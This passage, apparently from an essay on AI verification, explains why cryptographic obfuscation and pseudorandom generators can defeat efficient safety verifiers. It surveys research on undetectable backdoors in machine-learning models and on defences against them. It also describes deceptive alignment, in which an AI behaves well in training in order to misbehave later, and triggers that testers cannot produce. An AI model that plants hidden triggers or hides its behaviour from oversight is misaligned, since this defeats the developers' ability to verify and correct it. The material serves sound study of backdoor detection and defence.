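Even if verification is NP-hard, an efficient verifier might fail only on circuits so rare that nobody encounters them. Cryptographers need problems that are hard in almost every instance and that they can produce together with their solutions, and determining what a circuit does can be such a problem.

### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

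A one-way function f is efficient to compute but hard to invert. If somebody picks x at random and reveals only f(x), no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding x or any other input with the same output. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. Because x is random, the difficulty of inverting f is a form of average-case hardness.

Every cryptographic scheme has a security parameter, usually written λ, which sets the length of its secrets. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, use the standard definition of "negligible": a quantity is negligible if, for every constant c, it is below 1/λᶜ for all large enough λ. So 1/2^λ is negligible, but 1/λ¹⁰ is not. An attack with a negligible chance of success still has a negligible chance after polynomially many attempts.

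A pseudorandom generator G is an efficient function that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. More precisely, every efficient test must have a negligible advantage, which is the difference between how often it accepts G's outputs and how often it accepts truly random strings. The outputs are still far from random. If G turns 128 bits into 256, it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, but no efficient test can recognise which ones.

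One-way functions exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved that anyone who has a one-way function can build a generator from it. In the other direction, a generator that doubles the length of its seed is a one-way function, because an algorithm that could recover seeds could also tell the generator's outputs from random strings. Nobody has proved that either exists. A proof would show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, an efficient algorithm could always find the seed.

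### A circuit with a hidden input

Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed to 256 bits. A practical candidate uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. It takes the seed as the key, encrypts two fixed 128-bit blocks, and joins the results. For any 256-bit string y, let C_y be the circuit that takes a 128-bit input x and outputs 1 if G(x) = y and 0 otherwise. With AES, this circuit needs fewer than 100,000 gates. Anyone inspecting it can see both G and y.

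Suppose that someone picks y at random. The chance that any seed produces it is at most 2¹²⁸/2²⁵⁶, or about 3 in 10³⁹, so C_y almost certainly never outputs 1. Now suppose that someone picks a random seed s instead and sets y = G(s). This circuit does output 1, on the input s. An efficient verifier V that could tell these two cases apart would break the generator:

1. Take a 256-bit string y, which is either random or an output of G.
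2. Write the circuit C_y, which only requires copying y into a template.
3. Run V on C_y. If V reports that the circuit never outputs 1, answer "random". Otherwise, answer "output of G".

Suppose V approves a fraction p of the circuits with a random y and a fraction q of those with a hidden input. The advantage of this test is the difference between p and q, which must be negligible if G is a pseudorandom generator. On an equal mixture of the two kinds of circuit, V would therefore do at most negligibly better than a coin toss.

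Trying every input would settle the matter, as it does for any circuit, but there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, inputs. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ a second would need about 10¹³ years, almost 800 times the age of the universe. A quantum computer running Grover's search algorithm would need only about 2⁶⁴ evaluations of G, but doubling the length of the seed would cancel that gain.

The definitions strictly apply to generators with ever longer seeds, not to one fixed length. For 128 bits, the practical claim is that nobody knows a way to find the seed much faster than trying every possible seed.

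The circuit C_y is small. The verification competition described earlier included image networks with 138 million parameters, more than a thousand times the number of gates in C_y. Verification tools make progress on large networks when they can bound many outputs at once, but a good generator has no structure that would support such bounds.

Whoever chose s knows the input that makes the circuit output 1 and can prove it to anyone by revealing s. This would be impossible in "Pessiland", where nobody can generate hard problems together with their solutions. People who don't know s are very unlikely to find it, by testing or by accident, so a circuit that does something harmful on that input alone is dangerous in practice only if someone remembers s.

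The difficulty also applies only to a verifier who must judge the circuit without knowing how it was made. Someone who saw y chosen by 256 coin tosses would be nearly certain that C_y never outputs 1.

### What a cautious verifier can still do

A sound verifier never approves a circuit with a hidden input, so its q is zero. Its p must then be negligible, so it approves almost none of the circuits with a random y, although nearly all of those circuits are safe. Neither Rice's theorem nor NP-hardness implies anything this strong, since both allow a sound verifier to approve most of the safe systems it checks.

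But a verifier can recognise the template, which compares a generator's output with a fixed string, and refuse every circuit that contains it. This loses nothing useful, because the safe circuits it refuses always output 0, and anyone who needs such a circuit can write a simpler one. The same answer worked against HaltHarm, which contains a visible call to HarmHumans().

The cryptographic objection therefore depends on hiding the comparison, so that a circuit with a hidden input looks like one a verifier would want to approve.

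### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Program obfuscation offers a way to do this. No method can provide virtual black-box obfuscation for every program, but Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, that their impossibility proof does not rule out. An indistinguishability obfuscator O is an efficient algorithm that uses random bits to rewrite circuits and meets two conditions:

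- The circuit O(C) computes exactly the same function as C.
- If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than a negligible advantage.

The requirement of equal size is easy to meet, because one can pad the smaller circuit with gates that have no effect.

The definition does not cover circuits that compute different functions, and it does not guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. Goldwasser and Rothblum gave a more intuitive account of what it does guarantee in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*. They call an obfuscator "best-possible" if anything that can be efficiently learned from the obfuscated circuit can also be efficiently learned from every circuit of similar size that computes the same function. They proved that, for efficient obfuscators, this is equivalent to indistinguishability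 obfuscation. Such an obfuscator therefore hides a fact about a program if some way of writing that program, at a similar size, would hide it.

The requirement that O be efficient is essential. Barak and colleagues noted that an inefficient obfuscator can simply list all circuits of the same size as C in a fixed order and return the first that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits then produce the same result, so nobody can tell which one was the original. But this method would help a verifier, because every circuit that never outputs 1 would become the same standard circuit, which the verifier could easily recognise.

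### Closing the gap in two steps

Let Z be a circuit that always outputs 0, padded to the same size as C_y. The aim is to show that an obfuscated circuit with a hidden input looks like an obfuscated copy of Z. The definition of obfuscation does not give this directly, because the two circuits compute different functions. The proof passes through a circuit with a random y:

1. Choose y at random. Except with probability at most 1/2¹²⁸, C_y never outputs 1, so it computes the same function as Z. No efficient verifier can therefore tell O(C_y) from O(Z).
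2. Now choose a random seed s and set y = G(s). If an efficient verifier could tell this O(C_y) from one with a random y, anybody could test whether a string came from G by building the circuit, obfuscating it and running the verifier. That would break the generator.

A verifier's advantage in telling O(Z) from the obfuscated circuit with a hidden input is therefore at most the sum of its advantages in the two steps, plus 1/2¹²⁸. All three quantities are negligible. The argument needs O to be efficient because the test in step 2 has to run O.

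*A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025) states a closely related result for point functions, which output 1 on exactly one input. It derives an obfuscator for them from indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions that never give two inputs the same output, provided both are secure even against attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time.

The argument also works for useful circuits. Let F be any useful circuit with at least 128 input bits, and let F_y be a circuit that produces some harmful output when G maps the first 128 bits of the input to y, and otherwise gives the same outputs as F. For a random y, F_y almost certainly computes the same function as F. Repeating the two steps shows that an obfuscated F, suitably padded, looks just like an obfuscated version that responds harmfully to a hidden input.

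An efficient verifier that never approves the harmful version must therefore refuse nearly every obfuscated copy of F. Searching for a template no longer helps, and a cautious verifier now refuses some useful programs.

The verifier could still insist on programs that nobody has obfuscated. A developer who obfuscated F for commercial reasons could show the verifier F and the random bits that O used. The verifier would check that F is safe, run O again with the same bits, and confirm that the result matches. Since O never changes what a circuit computes, this would prove that the obfuscated copy is safe. A developer who had hidden a harmful response could not do this, because O cannot turn a safe F into a harmful circuit.

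So the difficulty arises when there is no readable original, or when the developer withholds it. A customer can refuse to buy conventional software from a developer who withholds the original. A trained network has no readable original, and its weights may or may not be as hard to analyse as obfuscated code.

### From a slight hope to a construction

Barak and colleagues proposed indistinguishability obfuscation in 2001 with little reason to think it was achievable. In the 2010 version of the paper, they expressed "some (very slight) hope", based on the inefficient obfuscator. Garg and colleagues proposed the first efficient candidate in 2013, and many others followed.

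In *On the Complexity of Compressing Obfuscation*, Asharov, Komargodski and colleagues (2022) reported that researchers had found attacks on every obfuscation candidate known at the time, although some of the attacks applied only to an underlying encoding scheme. Jain and colleagues explain that all earlier constructions needed new assumptions, introduced specifically to prove obfuscation secure. Several of these assumptions turned out to be false.

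Jain, Lin and Sahai released a construction in August 2020, and published it in 2021, that rests on four assumptions with a longer history:

- **SXDH.** In certain algebraic groups, anyone can compute gˣ from g and x. But given gˣ and gʸ for random x and y, no efficient algorithm can tell gˣʸ from a random element.
- **Learning with errors (LWE).** A system of linear equations looks random if each equation contains a small random error.
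- **Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields.** This is similar, but most equations are exact and a few contain large errors.
- **Very simple pseudorandom generators.** There are generators in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits, however long the seed is.

Cryptographers had introduced all four for other purposes, such as ordinary encryption, and had tried to break them for years. Jain and colleagues need a stronger form than usual, called subexponential hardness, in which the problems must resist efficient algorithms and also some slower ones that take about 2 to the power λᶜ steps, for a constant c above zero. They note that the best known attacks on their version of LPN take subexponential time.

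A large quantum computer would break SXDH, because Shor's algorithm efficiently solves the discrete logarithm problem behind it. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several candidates meant to resist quantum attacks. One, from 2025, relies on a well-known lattice assumption, NTRU, and a new one, Equivocal LWE. Researchers have had much less time to attack Equivocal LWE, so for now resistance to quantum computers means relying on less thoroughly tested assumptions.

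### The state of obfuscation in 2026

None of these constructions is close to practical use, as Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) say in the abstract of *Diamond iO*, revised in June 2026. In many recent schemes, running the obfuscated circuit requires repeating an encryption algorithm for each input bit, with each encryption nested inside another. *Diamond iO* replaces this step with matrix multiplication, which removes one large source of delay but not the others.

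PSE, a research team at the Ethereum Foundation, is trying to turn such schemes into working software. Its 2026 roadmap, *Machina iO*, lists obfuscating programs with 64 or more input bits as a goal and gives overall progress as 10%. The example with the hidden input needs 128 bits.

Engineers currently leave obfuscation out of designs that could use it. In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) designed circuits for a digital signature scheme in which a quantum key can sign only one message. The scheme is insecure without obfuscation, but they built the unobfuscated version and marked where obfuscation would have to go. Even the best obfuscation scheme they found added too much overhead, although the size of its obfuscated circuits grows only slightly faster than in proportion to the size of the originals.

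The security proofs also have a weakness. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence* (Jain and Jin, 2022) points out that the proof for every known general construction loses a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the input. Such a proof turns an attack on the obfuscator into an attack on the underlying assumption, but for 128 input bits the resulting attack could be weaker by a factor of around 2¹²⁸. To rule out attacks on the obfuscator, one has to assume that even very weak attacks on the assumption are impossible, which is one reason for requiring subexponential hardness.

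Jain and Jin avoid the loss for programs whose equivalence has a proof in a particular formal theory. Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, obtain obfuscation of this kind for Turing machines without assuming subexponential hardness. Neither result covers the two-step argument as it stands, because the argument's first step compares Z with a circuit C_y whose y is random, and there is no obvious short proof that such a circuit never outputs 1. Other researchers are trying to make obfuscated programs smaller. Jain, Jin and colleagues call this a central line of inquiry in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*.

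These practical problems matter less for the objection than for engineers. If an obfuscator exists, no efficient verifier can be both sound and useful on obfuscated circuits, however long they take to produce. But because producing them is impractical, nobody is likely to encounter one soon, whereas a programmer could write the unobfuscated circuit C_y today.

### Comparison with undecidability

Asking the four questions that apply to any impossibility claim, and a fifth about what each result assumes, shows how the two objections differ.

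| | Rice's theorem | Pseudorandom generators with obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | All programs, including those that may never halt | Finite circuits that somebody produces by a stated method |
| How powerful is the verifier? | Any algorithm, with any finite amount of time | Efficient algorithms only |
| Does the verifier fail once or often? | On at least one program | On about half of an equal mixture of safe and unsafe circuits |
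| May it answer "don't know"? | Yes, and it might still approve every useful safe program | Yes, but it must refuse nearly all the obfuscated safe circuits |
| What does the result assume? | Nothing unproven | That one-way functions and efficient obfuscators exist |

Several replies to the undecidability objection do not answer the cryptographic one. Setting a time limit avoids Rice's theorem, but the cryptographic objection concerns circuits, whose running time is already limited. It also doesn't help to reply that the program on which a verifier fails depends on the verifier, so another verifier may judge it correctly, because a single method of producing circuits defeats every efficient verifier. For each of these circuits, some verifier does give the correct answer, such as one with s written into its code, but only someone who already knew s could choose that verifier.

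A more intelligent verifier would not help either if the assumptions are true, because they apply to every efficient algorithm, including any that an advanced AI system might discover or run. Such a system could still find the hidden input if it learned s in some other way or discovered that one of the assumptions was false.

The hardness result does not apply to a verifier with unlimited time, because it can try every input. Rice's theorem applies even then. This difference is important mathematically but matters little in practice, because trying every input could take 10¹³ years.

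### How much has to be assumed?

Rice's theorem is proved, but the cryptographic result depends on unproven assumptions that a single new algorithm could refute. These assumptions vary in strength. The visible circuit C_y needs only one-way functions, which are the basis of nearly all modern cryptography. Hiding the comparison also needs obfuscation, for which the evidence is newer and more limited.

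Obfuscation on its own does not make any problem hard. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could find the first circuit equivalent to a given one, so the obfuscator that Barak and colleagues dismissed as inefficient would be efficient. Obfuscation would then exist, but it would not hinder verifiers. Asharov and colleagues make the same point about a weaker form of obfuscation, and conclude that any use of it must separately assume that some problem is hard.

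That extra assumption can be surprisingly weak. In 2014 Komargodski and colleagues showed that, given an obfuscator, worst-case hardness is enough to obtain a one-way function. *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2025) describes their construction as quite simple when the obfuscator never makes mistakes. It uses the question of whether a circuit ever outputs 1:

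1. Let f(r) be the circuit that O produces from Z, the circuit that always outputs 0, when its random bits are r. Suppose that an efficient algorithm A can invert f, meaning that it recovers suitable random bits from the obfuscated circuit.
2. Take any circuit C of the same size as Z. Obfuscate C, and ask A for random bits that would turn Z into this result.
3. Check A's answer by obfuscating Z with those bits. If C never outputs 1, its obfuscated version looks like that of Z, so A succeeds about as often as it does on Z.
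4. If C does output 1 on some input, so does its obfuscated version. No random bits can turn Z into such a circuit, so the check always fails.

Repeating this a few times would reveal, for every circuit, whether it ever outputs 1. If no efficient algorithm can do that, f must be one-way. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP because it also covers algorithms that use randomness. Efficient obfuscation is therefore essentially incompatible with "Heuristica", a world where NP problems are hard only in the worst case. If obfuscators exist and some NP problems are hard in the worst case, then there are also circuits with hidden inputs that are hard to find on average.

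The objection does not depend on any particular cipher. If someone broke AES, C_y would need a different generator. Leonid Levin described an explicit function that is one-way if any one-way function exists, although it is far too slow for practical use. Asharov and colleagues describe ways to combine several candidate obfuscators into one that is secure if at least one of the candidates is, under some further standard assumptions. Defeating the visible-circuit example for every possible generator would require showing that no one-way functions exist, in which case almost all the encryption in use today would be breakable too.

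## What has been proved about hidden behaviour in learned functions?

A backdoor is a hidden change to a machine-learning model that alters its behaviour only on rare inputs, called triggers. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine a tax authority that buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. The model is correct on 90% of returns, but the company that trained it has a secret list of people whose returns always pass.

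A customer who inspects a model before using it may still miss a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that, for certain simple kinds of network, a dishonest trainer can deliver a backdoored classifier that no efficient algorithm can tell from an honest one, even given the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that either lattice problems or a related problem about structure hidden in random data is hard. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) claim that, for a restricted class of deep networks, honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would rarely separate them. They need standard cryptographic assumptions only to show that nobody without the secret can efficiently exploit the backdoor.

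As with obfuscated circuits, a verifier that never approves a backdoored model must also reject nearly all models without backdoors. But the customer has another chance to catch the backdoor, because it can't do any harm until the trigger arrives as an input.

### The defender's game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study whether a defender can recognise a trigger at that moment. The work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation in Berkeley. It concerns functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1, and that belong to a class known to both sides, such as all circuits up to a certain size. The game has four steps:

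1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\*, but the inputs on which the two functions differ may have a total probability of at most ε.
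4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with the trigger.

The defender has white-box access to the function it receives. It can also draw random inputs from the distribution and see the function's output on each, but nobody tells it what f would have output. It then accepts or rejects the input. It wins if it accepts when it has f, if it rejects when it has f\*, or if the attacker broke the rule in step 3. Guessing wins half the time. A class is defendable at a given ε with 99% confidence if a single method wins at least 99% of the time against every attacker.

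The random draw in step 2 is essential. Suppose that each function outputs 1 on exactly one input, and that the attacker could see x\* before choosing f. The attacker could choose f to output 1 on x\* and f\* to output 1 on some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor from f instead of adding one to f\*. The two functions differ on only two inputs. Whichever way the coin falls, the defender sees a function with one randomly placed 1 and an unrelated random input, so it can only guess.

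In the actual game, the attacker must commit to f before learning x\*. If all inputs are equally likely, f almost certainly outputs 0 on x\*, so f\* has to output 1 there. The defender can therefore almost always win by rejecting whenever the output is 1.

### Defence with unlimited computing power

How well an unlimited defender can do depends almost entirely on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the functions that output 1 above some threshold and 0 otherwise have VC dimension 1. They can give any single number either label, but no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. The class of all functions on n bits has VC dimension 2ⁿ.

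For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε against every attacker, and that no defender can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. If either formula gives less than one half, the bound is one half, because the defender can always guess. A defender can therefore win almost always exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d.

Suppose d is 1,000. If the attacker may change one input in a million, the best win rate a defender can guarantee is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If the attacker may change one input in a thousand, no defender can guarantee more than 50.05%.

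The limit on the defender comes from a set of d inputs that the class shatters. The attacker gives d − 1 of them probability ε each and puts the remaining probability on the last one, then picks f so that its labels on the d − 1 inputs are random. If the trigger is one of these d − 1 inputs, the attacker flips only that input's label. Because the class shatters the set, it contains a function with the new labels. These are just as random as the old ones, so the defender can only guess whether a label was flipped. The trigger is one of the d − 1 inputs with probability (d − 1)ε, and the defender loses half of those games.

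The successful defence combines learning with voting. If the defender could work out what f outputs on the input it received, it would only have to compare that with the output of the function it holds. It tries to predict f's output as follows:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function in hand.
2. Use a learning method to predict the label of the suspicious input from these examples alone. A method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 is wrong with probability at most d/m when it has m − 1 examples of a function from the class.
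3. Repeat with fresh examples many times, and take a majority vote.
4. Reject if most of the predictions disagree with the output of the function in hand.

The number of examples in step 1 is a compromise. More examples make each prediction more accurate, but if the given function is f\*, they also raise the chance that at least one has a changed label. With 1/(5ε) examples, that chance is at most one in five. Since the batches are independent, changed labels are very unlikely to spoil enough of them to change the result of the vote. Voting cannot remove the learning method's own errors as easily, because the method may get an unusual input wrong every time, and these errors account for the 15dε.

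With d = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, each prediction uses 200,000 examples and is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. The proof then allows the defender to miss about 2% of triggers and to reject about 1% of ordinary inputs, which could mean 10,000 false alarms per million ordinary inputs. The game gives the defender a trigger half the time, but a deployed model might receive one very rarely or never, so a defender with a high win rate in the game could still raise enough false alarms to be a nuisance in practice.

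Christiano and colleagues explain the defence as a kind of regularisation, a preference for more ordinary functions. When ε is far below 1/d, a backdoored function must have a strange exception that a function learned from a modest number of examples will usually lack. They obtain nearly the same bound without learning, by choosing a function at random from those in the class that are close to the given function and comparing the two functions' outputs.

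### Defence with limited computing power

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also define efficient defendability. A class is efficiently defendable if, for any δ greater than zero, the defender has a polynomial-time method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below one divided by some polynomial in n and 1/δ.

They compare this with PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a standard definition of efficient learning that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable if an efficient algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a program that agrees with that function on nearly all inputs. The algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs.

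Every class that is efficiently learnable in this sense is also efficiently defendable. The proof uses the same voting procedure but replaces the slow prediction method with the efficient learning algorithm.

A class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable. One example is a class of 2ⁿ functions on n bits, each with completely random outputs. Any two of them almost certainly differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal f\* to choose, and a defender who always accepts will win. Yet nobody can learn such a function efficiently, because its outputs on some inputs give no information about the others. The example is somewhat artificial, since writing down a random function takes an exponentially long table. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions, which have short descriptions, would also be a counterexample.

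Decision trees provide a more natural case in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree asks about one input bit at a time, and each answer leads either to another question or to a final output, called a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to run the tree once on the suspicious input and count the questions:

1. A path with k different questions ends at a leaf that a fraction 1/2ᵏ of all inputs reach.
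2. Suppose that f and f\* disagree on x\*, after k questions in f and k\* questions in f\*. They also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves, which is at least a fraction 1/2^(k + k\*) of all inputs.
3. That fraction can be at most ε, so k and k\* cannot both be small.
4. The trigger is random and f has a limited number of leaves, so x\* is unlikely to reach a very deep leaf of f. It must therefore reach a deep leaf of f\*.

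The defender rejects any input that takes too many questions. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and a tolerated failure rate of 1%, it rejects inputs that take 17 or more questions, and the proof requires ε to be below one in ten billion. This defence draws no random examples. Christiano and colleagues call it "mechanistic" because it checks how the function arrived at its output.

The same idea does not always work for formulas built from logic gates, where it could mean rejecting any input that causes an unusual combination of signals at some gate. Thomas Read found a formula with a single backdoored input in which every gate receives every possible combination of signals on at least an eighth of random inputs, so even the backdoored input causes no rare combination at any gate. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare event, so a mechanistic defence may still be possible,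 but it would have to find the right form first.

### Why general circuits cannot be defended efficiently

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation, the code-scrambling method described earlier, both exist. No efficient defender can then win noticeably more than half the time, even if f\* differs from f on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

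If one-way functions exist, there is a pseudorandom function whose output on one input stays unpredictable even to someone who can compute it on all the others, so the defender cannot work out what f would have output on the trigger. Obfuscation hides any sign that the code treats the trigger specially.

This result is stronger than the earlier one about circuits with a hidden input, because the defender has both the crucial input and the complete circuit and still cannot tell that anything is wrong.

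The defender's only obstacle is limited computing power. The VC dimension of a class is at most the number of bits needed to describe one of its functions. That number is polynomial for these circuits, while ε is only 1/2ⁿ, so a defender with unlimited computing power would win almost every time.

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether shallow circuits, in which the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of n, can be defended efficiently. Under a standard assumption about a problem in number theory, these circuits cannot be learned efficiently, so an efficient defence would have to use something other than learning.

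### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed one method in 2022 for models whose outputs are numbers between −1 and 1. The user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and uses the average of the model's outputs. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

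The averaged outputs vary smoothly. If two inputs are a distance r apart, their averages differ by at most about 3.84r/σ. With σ = 20, moving an input by 1 changes its average by at most about 0.19. A trigger that only slightly alters an ordinary input therefore has little effect. This guarantee needs no assumptions about the model, which matters because the user has no reason to trust the model.

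Keeping the averaged model accurate requires assumptions about the true answers and the inputs. If the inputs are spread uniformly over a region, and the true answer changes by at most L when the input moves by a distance of 1, averaging adds at most 2Lσ√d to the mean error, where d is now the number of coordinates in an input. For 10,000 coordinates, σ = 20 and L = 0.00001, this limit is 0.04. The user can also measure the averaged model's accuracy directly.

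The user has to choose a σ that is large compared with the alteration that activates the backdoor, but may not know how large that alteration is. An attacker who knows σ can plan for larger alterations, and if the user responds by increasing σ, the model eventually becomes too inaccurate to be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) add that averaging over nearby inputs fails if the model gives bad answers everywhere near the input the attacker cares about.

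They therefore query the model at inputs that may be far away. They compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The idea goes back to work on self-correcting programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting whole numbers modulo some number N gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, we can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of error, so the answer is wrong at most 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of u makes an error very unlikely. This works even if the program is always wrong about x + y itself.

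For machine-learning models, the cleaned-up answers must be essentially the same whichever model the producer supplied, as long as that model was accurate on average. If the answers do not depend on the producer's choice, a backdoor cannot influence them. They need not match the answers of any particular original model.

One of their methods applies when the true answer is close to a linear function of the input, and inputs are spread uniformly over a bounded convex region. To get an answer for a given input, the user picks two random points on a straight line with it, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. The model is probably accurate at both. The user extends the line through the two outputs to the original input, repeats this with other pairs, and takes the median of the results.

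The error in the answer grows with the number of coordinates n, although the number of queries stays the same. The model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs to give an answer within δ of the ideal one. With 100 coordinates, an answer within 1 unit requires a model that is usually accurate to within 0.0005. A similar method works for polynomials, but the errors can grow much faster.

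Another method replaces the whole model. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether a certain group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The method requires that all inputs be equally likely and that the true answers be close to a function in which every parity that appears has a substantial weight, as in a shallow decision tree. The user queries the model to find which parities matter, then estimates their weights from trustworthy labelled data. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so the replacement keeps nothing specific to the producer's model.

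Both methods need a model that is accurate on average, which the user can check on random labelled examples. They also need the true answers to have the right form, which the user generally has to assume. The 2024 paper shows that every black-box method needs some condition of this kind. If the true answers have no structure, querying the existing model is no better than collecting labelled examples, and the user might as well train a new model. Nobody has shown that the true answers in a task like writing or programming have a suitable form.

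These positive results are compatible with the impossibility result for circuits because the two settings restrict the attacker differently. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the distribution and the original function, but the trigger is random. In the 2024 paper, the attacker can choose the input but does not control the distribution or the true answers.

### A dishonest producer and a finished model

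All of this work assumes an attacker who wants to deceive the user and can choose the function for that purpose, while the user sees only the finished model and perhaps some data. A less powerful attacker may be unable to hide anything in the cryptographic sense. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples gives the model a backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same procedure, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

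Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depend on a secret. When the rule was learnable, both the backdoor and the defender's reconstruction succeeded. When learning the rule amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. The argument shows that reconstructing the rule from labelled examples of triggers is no harder than installing it. But in practice the defender may never have seen a trigger, and the argument leaves open how to obtain examples.

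Sometimes the user can also learn how the model was made. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that where training follows a standard procedure, the producer could supply a proof of having carried it out correctly. Producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training itself. The proof would also be of little use to a customer who is paying for the producer's expertise, because there would be no agreed procedure to check the training against.

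ARC is interested in backdoors because of a case that involves no dishonest producer. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that an AI system might behave well in training to get the chance to behave uncooperatively later. Such a system resembles a backdoored function, where f is the cooperative model and the triggers are the situations in which the system misbehaves. ARC acknowledges that the theorems are useful here only to the extent that the analogy holds.

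The analogy is weakest at step 2 of the game, because the defence by learning and voting relies on random triggers, and nothing makes a deceptive model's triggers random. Christiano and colleagues also find this defence unsatisfying because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model in the first place. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might detect the part of the computation that checks whether the model is in training.

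A developer who trains a model also knows far more about it than the defender in the game does, including the training data and every training step. In the impossibility result for circuits, a defender who had the secret key the attacker used to build f could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues would like to see versions of the game that give the defender this sort of information, to find out whether it allows efficient defence.

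## Are trained networks as hard to explain as obfuscated programs?

In the cryptographic results, someone chooses a secret seed, writes a circuit that reacts to it, and obfuscates the result to make it hard to read. Developers instead train neural networks by gradient descent. They start with random weights, then repeatedly measure the network's error on training examples, calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The network eventually performs well, although nobody decided how it should compute its answers. The cryptographic objection matters for such networks only if this process can produce programs as hard to analyse as obfuscated ones.

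### Why training may have no way to hide anything

Gradient descent is an efficient algorithm, so the assumptions that limit verifiers also limit it. The circuit C_y outputs 1 only if a pseudorandom generator turns its input into the string y. Given y, training cannot find such an input any more than a verifier can. It could plant a hidden seed only as a programmer would, by generating the seed, computing y from it and then keeping only y. Ordinary training doesn't reward this, because the response to an input that never occurs in the training examples has no effect on the measured error. Obfuscation also makes programs far larger, whereas a network has a fixed number of weights, which training adjusts to reduce error.

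Unlike the customer in the work on planted backdoors, a developer can also record the whole training process. If training did generate a secret, the record would contain it, though it might be hard to find.

### Why trained networks may be hard anyway

Customers can refuse obfuscated software that comes without a readable original, but the same policy would reject every large network, because none comes with one. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director since 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that people can measure how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves simple, randomly generated mathematics problems but can't predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

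Some hard cases don't involve a secret. If someone picks y by tossing coins, C_y almost certainly never outputs 1, but there is no obvious short proof of this. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* makes the general point that a lack of structure is hard to prove. For instance, mathematicians expect every digit to be equally common in π, but nobody has proved it. Similarly, the Turing machine Antihydra almost certainly runs forever, but nobody has proved that either. A network could also be safe even if no proof of its safety is short enough to find.

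A network could also have a trigger that testers cannot produce, even though its weights contain no secret. For example, it might misbehave only when its input includes the two prime factors of a published 400-digit number. The network can check them by multiplying them and comparing the result with the published number, but perhaps nobody knows the factors yet. Someone who understood the weights would see this check, so the trigger is dangerous only in a network that nobody can understand.

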